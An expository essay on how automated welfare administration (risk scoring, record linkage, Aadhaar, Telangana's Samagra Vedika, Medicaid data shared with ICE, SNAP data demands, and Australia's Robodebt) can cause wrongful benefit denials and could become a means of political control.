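# AI-Administered Welfare as a Tool of Political Control: Mechanisms, Cases and Safeguards

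## What conditional welfare is and how it can become control

A conditional benefit is a public payment or good that a person receives only while meeting set conditions. Examples include unemployment allowances, food vouchers, housing support and most state pensions. Clerks used to check the conditions, but software now does much of that work, and governments have adopted it to pay people faster, save staff time and catch fraud. The same software lets whoever controls it single out one person among millions and stop that person's benefits. In *Extreme poverty and human rights*, a report to the UN General Assembly, Alston (2019) warned that states risked "stumbling, zombie-like, into a digital welfare dystopia". Philip Alston was then the UN's Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty, an independent expert role, and his report is the best-known early statement of the worry that welfare could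 become a means of control.

An eligibility condition concerns a person's circumstances, such as income, age, residence or household. Canada, for instance, pays its basic old-age pension to people who are 65 or over and meet rules on legal status and residence. A conduct condition concerns behaviour. In Australia, for example, an unemployed person has to complete set activities and report them on an online dashboard, or the payment may stop. A political condition ties a benefit to voting, loyalty, silence or other political behaviour, and it does not have to be written in any statute. A local official imposes one by letting a family know that its monthly food box depends on attending the party's rally.

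### Why states attach conditions

The most obvious reason to attach conditions to welfare is a limited budget. A government can pay a little to everybody or more to those who need it most, and most lean towards the second. *Leveraging technology and data advances to improve social programme coverage*, a chapter by Adams for the OECD, reports that the share of New Zealand families who qualified for family tax credits fell from 72% in the 2010 tax year to 49% in 2020. This was partly because incomes rose and the government targeted the payments more tightly at poorer households.

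Another reason is fairness to taxpayers, who expect the benefits they fund to reach those who qualify. This expectation draws on a division of the poor into "deserving" and "undeserving". *Automated Government Benefits and Welfare Surveillance* (Zajko, 2023) shows that this division long predates computers. States also want to encourage work. Britain's Universal Credit, which replaced six earlier benefits and tax credits with one monthly payment, explicitly aimed to draw people into jobs and towards higher earnings.

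Some people who qualify for conditional welfare give up because they have to prove that they meet the conditions. New Zealand runs a hardship payment that lapsed after 13 weeks unless the claimant applied again. Officials modelled who was entitled to it and found that only about 68% of those people were receiving it.

Governments have also had an older, more political motive for providing welfare. Zajko cites historical work on Canada, where the architects of social security in the mid-twentieth century hoped to stabilise society, contain socialism and ease class conflict. A government can calm a whole electorate this way without knowing how any one person votes, but an official who wants to make a person's benefits depend on their politics needs some way to single out individuals.

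### One claim, step by step

In this example, a lone parent loses a warehouse job and claims a means-tested benefit, which is for people with little income or savings. Few agencies run every step below, and the order varies, but each is in use somewhere.

Agencies use three kinds of software to administer welfare. With a fixed rule, programmers write out the logic beforehand, often copying a formula from legislation, and the same inputs always give the same result. With a statistical model, developers fit a formula to past cases, and it returns a probability or a ranking. A language model is a statistical model trained on huge amounts of text to interpret and produce writing. Officials and journalists tend to call all three "AI". Zajko objects to this, and the shared label does blur a difference that matters to claimants who want to know why their payments stopped.

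The agency first checks the claimant's identity, to confirm that they exist and have not already claimed under another name. A fixed rule is enough to compare a number and a date of birth. If the agency takes a fingerprint or face photograph, a statistical model estimates how closely it resembles the stored one, and officials set the threshold for a match. A failed match can end the claim before anyone has considered the family's needs. Alston points out that scanners often cannot read the fingerprints of lifelong manual labourers.

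The next step is data matching, in which the agency compares the claimant's statements with tax, employment or housing records, often through a linked register, a database that joins records on the same person from several agencies or companies. The comparison usually follows a fixed rule, such as whether the declared income equals the tax office's figure. It can extend to details of home life. By the mid-2000s, Dutch authorities were looking for fraud by checking the water consumption at an address against the number of people who said they lived there. Data matching can also spare people from having to apply. Norway pays a child benefit automatically after a hospital birth, and close to half of Canada's new pensioners never fill in a form.

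Agencies again rely mostly on fixed rules to decide eligibility, because the law states the criteria. The OECD's *Effective use of AI in Social Security* describes a working example in Catalonia, where a 2015 law obliges energy companies to maintain a minimum supply to certain households that cannot pay. Each month the company sends the municipality a list of customers in arrears. Civil servants upload it, and the software fetches data on each customer's income and household, applies the rules and fills in a report. The older procedure took five exchanges of data, three rounds of consent and a manual assessment, and by one estimate more than half of the eligible households did not receive this protection. Since identical inputs produce identical results, a refused household can in principle trace the reason and dispute it.

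Language models mostly help with tasks surrounding this decision. Chatbots guide people through forms, though some only give scripted answers, and other machine-learning models sort emails or read scanned documents. The OECD (2025) found that agencies in its member countries used AI mainly for such support, back-office work and fraud detection, often in small trials.

Fraud detection uses a risk score, a number from a statistical model that ranks claimants by how likely their claim is thought to be wrong or fraudulent. In November 2026, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions was testing such a model to choose Universal Credit claims for review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported the department's assurance that staff would make all the decisions. But Zajko observes that governments often point to the person who makes the final decision, which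 draws attention away from how the software has shaped the choice that person faces. A reviewer who sees only flagged claims will find mistakes only among them. Some flagged claims will be correct, and these are called false positives. Our lone parent, for example, may have to produce months of bank statements because her record resembles those of people who broke the rules.

Most wrong payments are not fraud. In the United States the error rate for food stamps (SNAP, the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program) was 10.62% in fiscal year 2025. That figure includes underpayments as well as overpayments, and the errors were largely unintentional, as Blake notes in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) describes an application process full of confusion and accidental mistakes. States still have a strong reason to look for errors.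 Under a new federal law, most states with an error rate of 6% or more will eventually have to pay 5, 10 or 15% of the cost of benefits. Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have already bought AI tools to look for problem cases.

Once a claim is active, the agency checks whether the claimant is meeting the conduct conditions. This check, too, usually applies a fixed rule, such as a Friday deadline for reporting a job application. Statistical and language models could do more of the checking when the evidence comes as payslips and employers' letters. Stanford Health Policy's *AI Could Ease Looming Medicaid Work-Requirement Rollout* (2026) raises this possibility for Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, provided that officials deploy the technology carefully.

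Fixed rules govern how the payment is calculated and transferred to the recipient's bank account. Some countries pay onto a special card instead, which lets the agency or its contractor see where the money goes.

A sanction is a cut or stop in payment as a penalty for not meeting a condition. The software that applies it is generally the simplest in the chain, a rule that stops payment when someone misses an obligation. Under Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, this software can stop a payment without any human decision. The rule allows for an illness, a dead phone or a sick child only if someone wrote that exception into it beforehand.

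The last stage is the appeal, which people still decide, first in the agency and then in a tribunal. Here, who bears the burden of proving the claim right or wrong matters more than the software does. A claimant who bears this burden must reconstruct what happened in systems she has never seen, after the money is gone. Fixed rules at least give her a reason she can dispute, whereas a high risk score may leave her nothing to dispute except her resemblance to other people.

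### Error, harsh policy and political use

A claimant can be harmed at any of these steps. The loss feels much the same whatever the cause, but different causes require different evidence and remedies.

Error means the agency has broken its own rules by accident or carelessness. In 2015 the Auditor-General of Ontario reported 1,132 cases in which the province's new welfare software got eligibility or payment amounts wrong, involving about 140 million Canadian dollars. Sweden's Employment Service had to abandon an automated system in 2018 after problems that probably made up to 15% of its decisions wrong. The most notorious example is Robodebt, the Australian scheme that sent out vast numbers of faulty debt notices.

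Harsh policy that is openly enacted is a different matter, because people suffer even though the software does what legislators or ministers intended. The Australian suspensions are an example whenever the claimant really did miss the obligation. Zajko argues that surveillance of claimants does harm even where every decision is correct, since some people live in circumstances that make the rules impossible to follow. A change in the law might help them, but better software will not.

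Deliberate political use means that officials grant, withdraw or threaten to withdraw a benefit in order to influence political behaviour. Political scientists call the exchange of benefits for support clientelism. It was common long before computers, but critics of Venezuela's Patria platform, through which the state pays out bonuses, see the platform as a digital form of it. To establish political use, an investigator has to show that officials had this purpose, which neither a cruel rule nor a large number of wrongly stopped payments proves.

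These distinctions can be hard to maintain in practice. If a ministry learns that its system is cutting off people who are entitled to benefits, and keeps it running because it saves money, the error has become a policy. The American food-stamp rules could have a similar effect without anyone having to announce a cut. Kevin Thompson, the head of an investment firm, told Blake that states might reduce spending through stricter verification, which would make benefits harder to get even for people who qualify.

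The tools that agencies build to reduce errors and enforce harsh policies can also be used for political control. To prevent overpayment, an agency needs a reliable identity for every claimant, a linked register, a record of conduct and a quick way to halt a payment. An official who wanted to punish opponents would need the same four things and a list of opponents. Frequent errors would also make reprisals harder to detect, because if a critic's payment stopped before an election, neither the critic nor a judge could easily tell whether it was a reprisal or a mistake.

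Conditional welfare also builds habits in citizens and officials. Alston argues that digital systems have reversed accountability, because the state once had to answer to the citizen for an adequate standard of living, and now the citizen must keep convincing the state that she deserves help. He adds that governments impose demands on poor people that they could never have tried first on the better-off, and that some use the opportunity to influence whether people drink, whom they live with or whether they have children. In Ontario, caseworkers reportedly used subterfuge to get fair results from the new software. Although this is a poor way to run an office, staff who can bend a bad rule can also obstruct a bad order, and full automation removes those staff.

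### How far Alston's warning reaches

Alston drew on some 60 submissions, from 22 governments and from organisations and researchers in 34 countries, and on his own visits to the United States and Britain. He defined the digital welfare state as one whose technologies are used to "automate, predict, identify, surveil, detect, target and punish". He feared a dystopia that combined unrestricted data matching to expose the slightest irregularity, round-the-clock monitoring, intrusive conditions and severe sanctions. He acknowledged that critics would call the report one-sided, and replied that the technology already had plenty of advocates. Evidence submitted in response to a call can show that a harm occurs and how it comes about, but not how common it is.

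Most of his cases are errors or harsh policies. The closest to political coercion is Kenya. In 2019 the government there was reportedly threatening to take benefits and the vote away from people who had not joined a new biometric register, although the High Court had ordered that joining stay voluntary. Even this threat only pressured people to register, not to support a party.

Zajko looks at similar material and thinks there is more to fear from repeating the old harms of bureaucracy than from anything specific to AI. He also warns that describing AI as transformative feeds the hype. Alston's view is closer to this than it seems, since he too calls these systems the product of political choices. But he makes a further argument that depends on the data. Agencies promise to keep information collected for one purpose separate from other uses, and Alston considers such promises "largely illusory"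 because a change of government or an emergency, real or imagined, would be enough to end that separation.

That is a prediction, and the report gives no case of it coming true. Many people still seem to share the unease. In the OECD's 2024 survey of 27 countries, 37% of respondents did not trust their government with the data it collects on them through digital tools and AI, while 32% did. How much a new government could do by removing the partitions depends on what data its predecessors had stored behind them.

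## Identity registers and shared data

The data that worried Alston is usually scattered across government offices at first. The tax office has a record of a person's earnings, the transport department has one of her car, and the town hall has one of her address. While these records are separate, an official who wants all of them has to write to each office. A linked register shows them together on one screen. Agencies build such a register in several steps, and each step introduces new errors.

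### Joining the records

The simplest way to join records is to give everyone a number and write it into every database. India has done this with Aadhaar, a twelve-digit number that the government ties to a person's fingerprints, iris scans and photograph. Federal and state authorities linked welfare schemes to it to stop people from claiming under more than one name. At many of the shops that sell subsidised grain, customers must now scan a fingerprint before they can buy.

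The scan can fail because a customer's fingertips are worn or the connection is down. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2020) reports a randomised experiment on requiring these scans, covering 15 million people in Jharkhand, India. The requirement did not by itself reduce the amount of grain that went missing, but people who had not previously registered an Aadhaar number received 10% less. Losses fell sharply only when the state began using the scan records to decide how much grain to send each shop, and families then received less too. Aadhaar seems to have worked better for cooking gas. The blogger abhaskjha, in *Algorithmic Austerity*, cites ministry figures in which leakage from that subsidy fell from roughly 40% to under 5% after officials removed duplicate claimants. A failed scan is also less serious for gas than for grain,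 where it can leave a family without food.

Aadhaar confirms who a person is, but not whether she owns a car or a shop. To find that out, a state must search records that its departments compiled separately. Matching these records by a fixed rule works badly because the entries must agree exactly, and clerks may have entered the same man as "N Radha Murali Krishna" in one list and "N Radha Muralee Krishna" in another. "Entity resolution" software estimates the likelihood that two entries refer to the same person. Amnesty International (2024) studied the technique while investigating a system in the Indian state of Telangana, where the government could draw on more than 380 million records, about a dozen per resident.

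Comparing each of those records with every other would take about 72 quadrillion comparisons, since n records make n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The software therefore cleans the data, sorts it into blocks of records that look roughly alike, and compares only within a block. If a misspelling puts a woman's pension record and her land record in different blocks, the software will never connect them. Within a block it compares fields such as name, address, date of birth and father's name, gives each pair a score, and treats pairs above a threshold as a match. It then groups the matched pairs into clusters, each meant to represent one person. If a stranger's record is wrongly included in a cluster, the system may attribute his car and his job to that person.

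Someone has to choose the threshold. At zero the software would match everyone with everyone, and at an impossibly high value it would match nobody. Between these extremes, a lower threshold catches more improper claims and also produces more false positives, which here are families that the system wrongly marks as ineligible or as duplicates. Engineers often settle the matter by pricing each kind of mistake and choosing the threshold with the lowest total:

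total cost = (false positives × cost of each) + (missed cases × cost of each)

A welfare department can easily calculate what a missed fraud case costs, because the loss is the grain or pension it paid out. A wrongly refused ration harms the family but doesn't appear in any budget. Amnesty adds that a state that has paid for such a system needs it to find enough fraud to justify the expense, which also favours a low threshold for flagging people.

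Small error rates also add up across databases. Suppose that each eligible family is checked against 30 databases, any of which could disqualify it, and that each check has an independent 0.2% chance of a wrong match. About 6% of eligible families would have at least one wrong match (1 − 0.998³⁰).

### Samagra Vedika

Most of what outsiders know about Telangana's system, Samagra Vedika, comes from a year-long Al Jazeera investigation, republished by the Pulitzer Center as *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024). The company Posidex developed the system in 2016 for the Hyderabad police, who wanted profiles of people of interest. The state began testing it on subsidised food that year, and by 2018 most of the state's welfare schemes used it.

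A family in Telangana qualifies for a food card if its income is below a limit and nobody in it owns a four-wheeled vehicle, runs a business or has a regular job. The state's Samagra Vedika system searches up to 30 databases for records that match a family member closely enough and show that the family breaks one of these conditions. Officials had to give reasons and evidence to overrule the result, but could accept it without explanation.

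Bismillah Bee, a 67-year-old widow in Hyderabad, lost her card in 2016. Officials took four years to process her application for a new one, then refused it because the system had matched her husband Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali. With a charity's help, she traced the car to its real owner. Officials accepted that the match was wrong but refused her again, wrongly saying that her family earned too much. The burden of proof was on her throughout, and in January 2024 she was still waiting for a card.

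Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million food cards between 2014 and 2019 and rejected 142,086 new applications, all without notice. Some of the cancellations predate the algorithm, although reports often attribute all of them to it. In April 2022 India's Supreme Court ordered the state to check the cancelled cards in the field. The Deccan Herald's *Supreme Court questions Telangana over cancelling 21 lakh ration cards* quotes the order, which concerned cancellations under a 2016 central government directive that applied 17 criteria. Al Jazeera reports that the order covered 1.9 million cards, and the Deccan Herald reports 2.1 million.

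Only 491,899 households applied for the re-check. By July 2022 officials had processed 205,734 applications and approved 15,471, or 7.5%. That rate covers only the processed applications and can't safely be projected onto all the cancelled cards. Some of the households that never applied must have known that they did not qualify, while others had moved, given up or never heard of the re-check. The same officials who had trusted the software also did much of the checking. The state said that it tagged the wrong person with a vehicle or a house in fewer than 5% of cases and had corrected most of those. If it meant 5% of the 1.9 million cards, that would be as many as 95,000 households.

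Jayesh Ranjan, the state's top information technology official, defended the system by saying that the old home visits depended on officials' discretion and led to corruption, which is a fair complaint about many ration offices. But the state refused to release the source code, saying the company had rights over it. Amnesty spent a year trying to work around this refusal. It planned to feed invented records into EntityMatch, the general product that Samagra Vedika is built on, but abandoned the audit because access cost too much.

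### Inferred households and incomes

A state that matches every record correctly can still misjudge a family, because it also has to work out who lives together and what they live on. Many poorer countries estimate a household's wealth with a proxy means test, a formula based on visible signs such as the type of house or the electricity bill. Frota (2026), in *Social Protection Rights in the Age of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, cites research in which such tests missed more than 70% of the people they were meant to reach. Frota, of the International Labour Office, accepts that machine learning has reduced these errors in studies in Togo and Indonesia. But many families live near the poverty line, and their incomes can change faster than anyone updates the data.

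The Indian state of Haryana gives each family an eight-digit number and records its members' births, deaths, jobs, property and taxes. *Killing Welfare Algorithmically* (Sinha, 2024), an article in an Indian party weekly, reports that within three years the state stopped the pensions of 277,115 elderly people and 52,479 widows whom it had listed as dead. Most of them may well have died, but thousands had not, and some of those had to apply repeatedly to prove that they were alive. Other claimants lost benefits because the system had wrongly predicted their income or employment.

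Brazil's checks focus on who lives with whom. Its cash programme, Bolsa Família, covers around 21 million families, and a household that registers as two can collect twice. According to a post by abhaskjha, a review called Pente-Fino ("fine-tooth comb") compares more than 30 federal databases to find one-person households that may be such splits. Activists and the public defender's office have found that it regularly flags people who really do live alone, including pensioners and young people who have left the favela, as well as families in informal settlements that share one address. The post gives no count of these errors.

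Serbia's Social Card, a register launched in 2022, worked without the machine learning that Telangana uses to link its records, but it still held wrong information about people's circumstances. Frota, drawing on Amnesty's research, reports that it excluded an estimated 22,000 to 27,000 people, a disproportionate number of them Roma or disabled. The data was often out of date or in the wrong category. The register counted cars that their owners had long since sold for scrap, treated the small sums people made from collecting recycling as earnings, and in one case recorded a donation towards a funeral as income. Social workers could once have corrected such errors by visiting the home, but the new system restricted their discretion to do so.

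### From welfare to other uses

Function creep is the gradual use of data or a system for purposes other than its original one. In Telangana, a police tool became a welfare tool, and data also leaked from the electoral roll. The Reporters' Collective's *Top ECI official confirm voter data leak* traces the leak to 2015, when India's election commission let two states link voter records to Aadhaar on state-run servers. The Supreme Court stopped the linking that year, but the commission never required the states to delete the data they held. In September 2025, Telangana's chief electoral officer confirmed that someone had used voters' names, photographs and identity cards beyond their original purpose. The state also kept using Samagra Vedika after another party took office in December 2023. The South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024) reported a month later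 that the software was screening new ration card applicants.

The United States offers the clearest case so far of a new government ending a promised separation. For years the federal agency that runs Medicaid had a policy of not giving patients' data to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) for use against immigrants, and ICE had a policy, dating from 2013 or earlier, of not using it. Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts this history in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part the PI* (2025). The Economic Policy Institute notes in *HHS shares personal information on Medicaid recipients with immigration enforcement agency* that the government had explicitly told people enrolling that it would not use their information this way. In June 2025, five months into Donald Trump's second term, the Medicaid agency began sending data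 to ICE.

A group of states sued, and in August 2025 Chhabria blocked the sharing because the agencies had not explained their change of policy. The agencies then published their reasons. Under federal law, agencies' records on the identity and location of foreigners "shall be made available" to the Department of Homeland Security, and ICE wanted current addresses. It gave "little to no weight" to the fact that people living in the country unlawfully had relied on the old policy.

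In December, Chhabria accepted much of this in the same court's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025). He called the agencies' documents "hardly masterpieces" but found that they met a lenient legal test. He allowed ICE to obtain the immigration status, address, phone number, date of birth and Medicaid number of people living in the country unlawfully. He barred it from obtaining any other data from the 22 states that sued, because the government could not say clearly whether it also wanted medical records or data on citizens.

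NHPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026) reports that the limits were soon broken. On 7 January 2026 the Medicaid agency sent ICE a file on millions of people, including some who were in the country legally. Another file, on refugees in Minnesota, included American citizens. Chhabria paused the sharing in late May, and ICE was supposed to delete the files. In July the government admitted that the Medicaid agency had accidentally sent the large file again. ICE deleted it, searched more widely a day later, and found that half a dozen users still had the January copy. An ICE section chief told the court that it was hard to be sure a search had found every version. ICE had also passed the data to Palantir, the company behind an app that shows agents the addresses of people they might deport. Palantir said that it had purged the file.

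The government shared the data under an openly enacted policy, and a judge found the core of that policy lawful. The government said that it had sent the records of citizens and legal residents by mistake, and that nobody had used the re-sent file for law enforcement. Even so, a court could not undo the transfer simply by ordering deletion. Becker's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data* reports that at a hearing on 3 September 2026, Chhabria ruled out ICE access to data on people with valid visas and told the two sides to work out an agreement covering others who are in the country lawfully but temporarily.

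### Records in return for funds

Food-stamp records were harder for the federal government to get because the states keep them. In March 2025 Trump ordered agencies to secure "unfettered access" to data from every state programme that receives federal money. The Department of Agriculture (USDA) then demanded the names, birth dates, addresses and Social Security numbers of everyone who had applied for or received food stamps since January 2020. It later asked for immigration status, income and assets. The department said it wanted to check whether states were deciding eligibility correctly and to find fraud.

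It threatened to withhold funds from states that refused, including up to $338 million a quarter from California. Michigan Public (2025) describes these as administrative funds worth billions of dollars a year across the suing states. This is a conduct condition applied to a state government instead of an individual claimant. Kansas, which refused without joining the lawsuit, had $10 million withheld and appealed, according to the Salina Post (2025).

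Judge Maxine Chesney blocked the penalties in October 2025. When the USDA tried again with new data-protection terms, she sided with the states in the *Order Granting in Part Plaintiff States' Motion to Enforce or Expand* (2026). The food-stamp law lets the USDA inspect records under security terms that the state has agreed to, and it restricts the use of applicants' information to running and enforcing benefit programmes. She found that the proposed terms would have let the USDA pass the data to bodies not involved in that work. She rejected some of the states' arguments, finding that a state may not refuse reasonable terms and that the USDA had adequately explained why it now wanted complete records instead of samples.

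In June 2026 the Justice Department sued Kentucky, Pennsylvania, Michigan and Minnesota for their SNAP records. It said data from states that had complied pointed to billions of dollars a year in overpayments and fraud. The Associated Press' *A judge says she'll rule that the US still cannot force states* (2026) noted that, as of February, the administration had not published the details behind such claims. In October a federal judge paused the Michigan case until a California court rules on the same legal question, according to Law360's *Feds' Mich. SNAP Records Fight Paused Pending Calif. Ruling*.

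The USDA demanded data from all the states and made its threats after states refused. Every suing state except Nevada, which had handed over its data, has a Democratic governor. This pattern is consistent with political punishment, but equally consistent with a government that wants the data and meets resistance mostly from the other party.

Britain's Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025 allows the Department for Work and Pensions to require banks to examine accounts that receive Universal Credit, Pension Credit or Employment and Support Allowance, and to report those that appear to break the rules. For example, an account might hold more than £16,000, the savings limit for Universal Credit. Previously, officials needed grounds to suspect a particular person before requesting their bank details. The Act forbids banks to hand over transactions, and ministers excluded the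 state pension from the scheme. Ministers argue that undeclared savings are a large source of overpayment and that staff will investigate each flag before changing a payment. Civil liberties groups object that banks will search millions of accounts whose holders are not under suspicion. A flag can also be wrong, because some money, such as certain compensation payments, does not count towards the limit. Ministers can add further benefits by regulation, which could lead to function creep.

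### Staying away

People weigh the value of a benefit against the risks of applying for it. A parent without legal status may fear how the family's address on the application form will be used, and an American-born child can lose health cover as a result. Even an accurate assurance from the agency may not help much once families have seen it withdraw an earlier one.

Researchers have measured this fear mainly around immigration enforcement. In *Fear and the Safety Net*, Alsan and Yang (2018) studied Secure Communities, a programme that sent immigration authorities the fingerprints of people arrested by local police. ICE introduced it in different counties at different times, so they could compare places before and after it began. Enrolment in food stamps and subsidised health insurance fell among Hispanic citizens, who could not themselves be deported. The drop was largest in households of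 mixed immigration status and where fear of deportation was highest. The effect was weaker in cities that limited their cooperation with ICE.

A survey by the Urban Institute, a research organisation in Washington, found a similar effect. About one in seven adults in immigrant families said that they or a relative had avoided a public benefit in 2018 for fear of harming a future green card application. The government had just proposed counting more kinds of benefit against such applicants. The fear here was of a penalty for claiming, while in Alsan and Yang's study it was of arrest, so neither result isolates the effect of handing over benefit records.

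Enrolment totals since 2025 cannot settle the question either. OPB's *Judge halts Trump administration efforts to impose conditions on SNAP* (2026) reports that the number of Americans on food stamps fell by nearly 4.3 million in the year to January 2026, but Congress tightened the programme's requirements during the same year.

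## Automated eligibility and debt decisions

An agency that has joined its records can also let software act on them, for example by calculating that a claimant was overpaid and billing her for the difference. Australia did this with one line of arithmetic in the Robodebt scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia*, Beach (2026), the Federal Court judge who approved the latest compensation, puts the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government collected about A$751 million of this before it stopped.

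### Averaging a year's income

People on Australian unemployment and student benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, and the law based each payment on that fortnight's earnings. The tax office usually had only a total for a longer period, often the whole year. The Department of Human Services, whose offices are known as Centrelink, divided this total evenly among the fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the department inferred that the person had under-reported their income. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report on six people involved in the scheme, describes the procedure in detail.

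For example, a woman might earn A$2,600 a fortnight for ten fortnights, then lose her job and earn nothing for the other sixteen. She claims benefits only in those sixteen and truthfully reports no income. Averaged over all 26 fortnights, her A$26,000 for the year comes to A$1,000 a fortnight.

| | 10 fortnights in work | 16 fortnights out of work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$2,600 | A$0 |
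| Claims a benefit | No | Yes |
| Reports to Centrelink | Nothing to report | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Apparent undeclared income | Not checked | A$1,000 |

The size of her debt depends on how fast the benefit shrinks as earnings rise. Suppose, to keep the sums simple, that a claimant can earn A$100 a fortnight freely and then loses 50 cents of benefit for each further dollar. The software would calculate:

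(A$1,000 − A$100) × 0.5 × 16 fortnights = A$7,200

She owes nothing. Averaging gives the right answer only for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, and many people on benefits do not. For people like her, the error favours the government, because averaging moves wages from fortnights when they were working and had no benefit to lose into fortnights when they were receiving benefits. Anyone who went on and off benefits as casual work came and went was likely to get a debt this way.

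The problems with income averaging were easy to see. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor at the Australian National University, warned about them in 2017. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, he remembers thinking that officials "can't possibly have done that".

### Making claimants disprove the debt

The department's letter asked the recipient to show that she had not under-reported her income. If she could not, the department used the average and demanded the difference. The woman in the example would have to find payslips for ten fortnights, possibly from an employer that had since closed. The scheme went back as far as the 2010–11 tax year. The department also issued debts to people who had moved house and never saw the letter.

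Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that the department had the power to demand these documents itself. It chose to put the burden of proof on recipients, which is largely why the scheme was cheap to run. Before automation, staff checked roughly 20,000 suspicious cases a year by hand. By Christmas 2016, the department was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the Law Society Journal's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*.

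Officials recovered the money by cutting later benefits, keeping tax refunds and drawing on bank accounts. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) reports that in 2017 Centrelink took A$11,500 overnight from the account of Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse in Melbourne who had just finished maternity leave and had already agreed to a payment plan.

### Warnings from 2014 to 2019

The government had legal advice against averaging before the scheme began. In late 2014, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, pointed out that the statute required officials to consider actual fortnightly earnings. A note to ministers in February 2015 therefore said that the plan would need a change in the law, but by March the proposal for Cabinet said that no change was needed. It no longer mentioned averaging and falsely stated that the government would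 go on assessing income as before. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March as one of 51 budget proposals in the social services portfolio.

Politics helped Robodebt win approval. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, had called himself a "strong welfare cop on the beat" that January. His officials knew that he wanted savings, and the government expected the package containing the scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

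The department paused the scheme in January 2017 to improve how it worked, after newspapers reported complaints about wrong debts. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, whose office investigates complaints against federal agencies, examined the scheme and concluded in April that it complied with the law. The department then resumed the scheme. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation.

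Alan Tudge, the human services minister, fought the scheme's critics in the media. Beach quotes the public inquiry's finding that he abused his power by using information about benefit recipients to distract from and discourage commentary on the scheme. This part of Robodebt comes closest to political use. The debts were meant to save money, and nobody has shown that officials chose whom to bill based on people's opinions. But a claimant who saw how the minister responded to complaints had a reason to keep quiet about her own.

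The department received more warnings in July 2017. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* recounts that a senior tax official told the department to "cease and desist" from using tax data unless it could give assurances about how it did so. The barrister Peter Hanks told a conference that averaging was unlawful, and a department lawyer in the audience passed a summary to the head of the department.

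In 2018, prompted by a tribunal decision and an article by the law professor Terry Carney, Social Services asked the law firm Clayton Utz for advice. The firm's draft that August described averaging as impermissible. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, nobody finalised the draft or acted on it. Lawyers Weekly's *Compromised in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* adds that Social Services did not urgently pass it to the department sending the debt notices.

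The government's solicitor advised in March 2019 that the robodebt scheme was probably unlawful. InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022) reports that when Madeleine Masterton challenged a A$40,000 debt in the Federal Court that year, the department dropped the debt and so avoided a ruling on averaging. The scheme ended only after the Solicitor-General, the government's top legal adviser on such questions, confirmed in September that parts of it broke the law.

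The appeals tribunal had told the department much the same in many individual cases, but it did not routinely publish its first-level social security decisions. A claimant could win and have her own debt corrected while the rule stayed in place for everyone else.

Most of the harm from Australia's Robodebt scheme came after the government had good reason to stop it. The *Government response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* cites 220,439 reviews of claimants before 2017 and about 929,000 after, so roughly four-fifths came in the later period. Not every review produced a debt, so these are not counts of victims. They still make it difficult to describe the scheme as a simple error. It may have started as an error by ministers who had not read the legal advice closely, but from 2017 the government chose to continue it.

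### Findings and compensation

Australia's new government, elected in 2022, set up a Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel witnesses to give evidence. Its head, Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in her July 2023 report. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, she thought officials had taken little interest in whether the scheme was lawful, and some had gone to great lengths to hide that it was not. She found that the Ombudsman, the privacy regulator, the office that coordinates government legal work and the appeals tribunal had all failed to stop it. The evidence also suggested that there was very little welfare fraud.

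The Australian Greens' *Robodebt* cites the Royal Commission's calculation that the scheme cost the government a net A$565 million after refunds and other expenses.

In 2020 the government reduced the averaged debts to zero and began refunding what it had collected. A class action settled the following year for a further A$112 million, shared among people who had repaid something. Then the Royal Commission published thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen. Two members of the class, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, sought to reopen the settlement, arguing that the documents supported a claim of misfeasance in public office. To win such a claim, a claimant must show that an official knew an act was unlawful, or recklessly ignored the possibility, and also knew of or ignored the likely harm.

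The government settled again, and on 23 June 2026 Beach approved another A$475 million in compensation, plus up to A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs. He called the scheme "a fiasco in public administration" and thought the case for misfeasance was stronger for the years from 2017 on. The government admitted no liability, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement*, and no court has decided whether any official committed misfeasance.

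People who repaid money on an unlawful debt can take a fixed A$1,750 without further proof. Those who never paid, or who turned out to owe at least as much as they had paid, can get A$1,000 if they show that the debt caused them some other loss. Anyone who wants more must file evidence and wait for an individual assessment, and payments for psychiatric illness are capped at A$50,000. The settlement also covers people who became ill after the death of someone close to them, if the debt contributed to that death. Beach noted that there were many documented deaths connected with Robodebt.

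About 116,000 people had registered for the robodebt settlement by March 2026. One objector complained that it made people prove harm from a time when they could least afford a doctor, a burden similar to the one robodebt itself imposed. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, fixed payments will go out between October 2026 and March 2027, and the first individually assessed payments will follow in mid-2028, almost nine years after robodebt ended.

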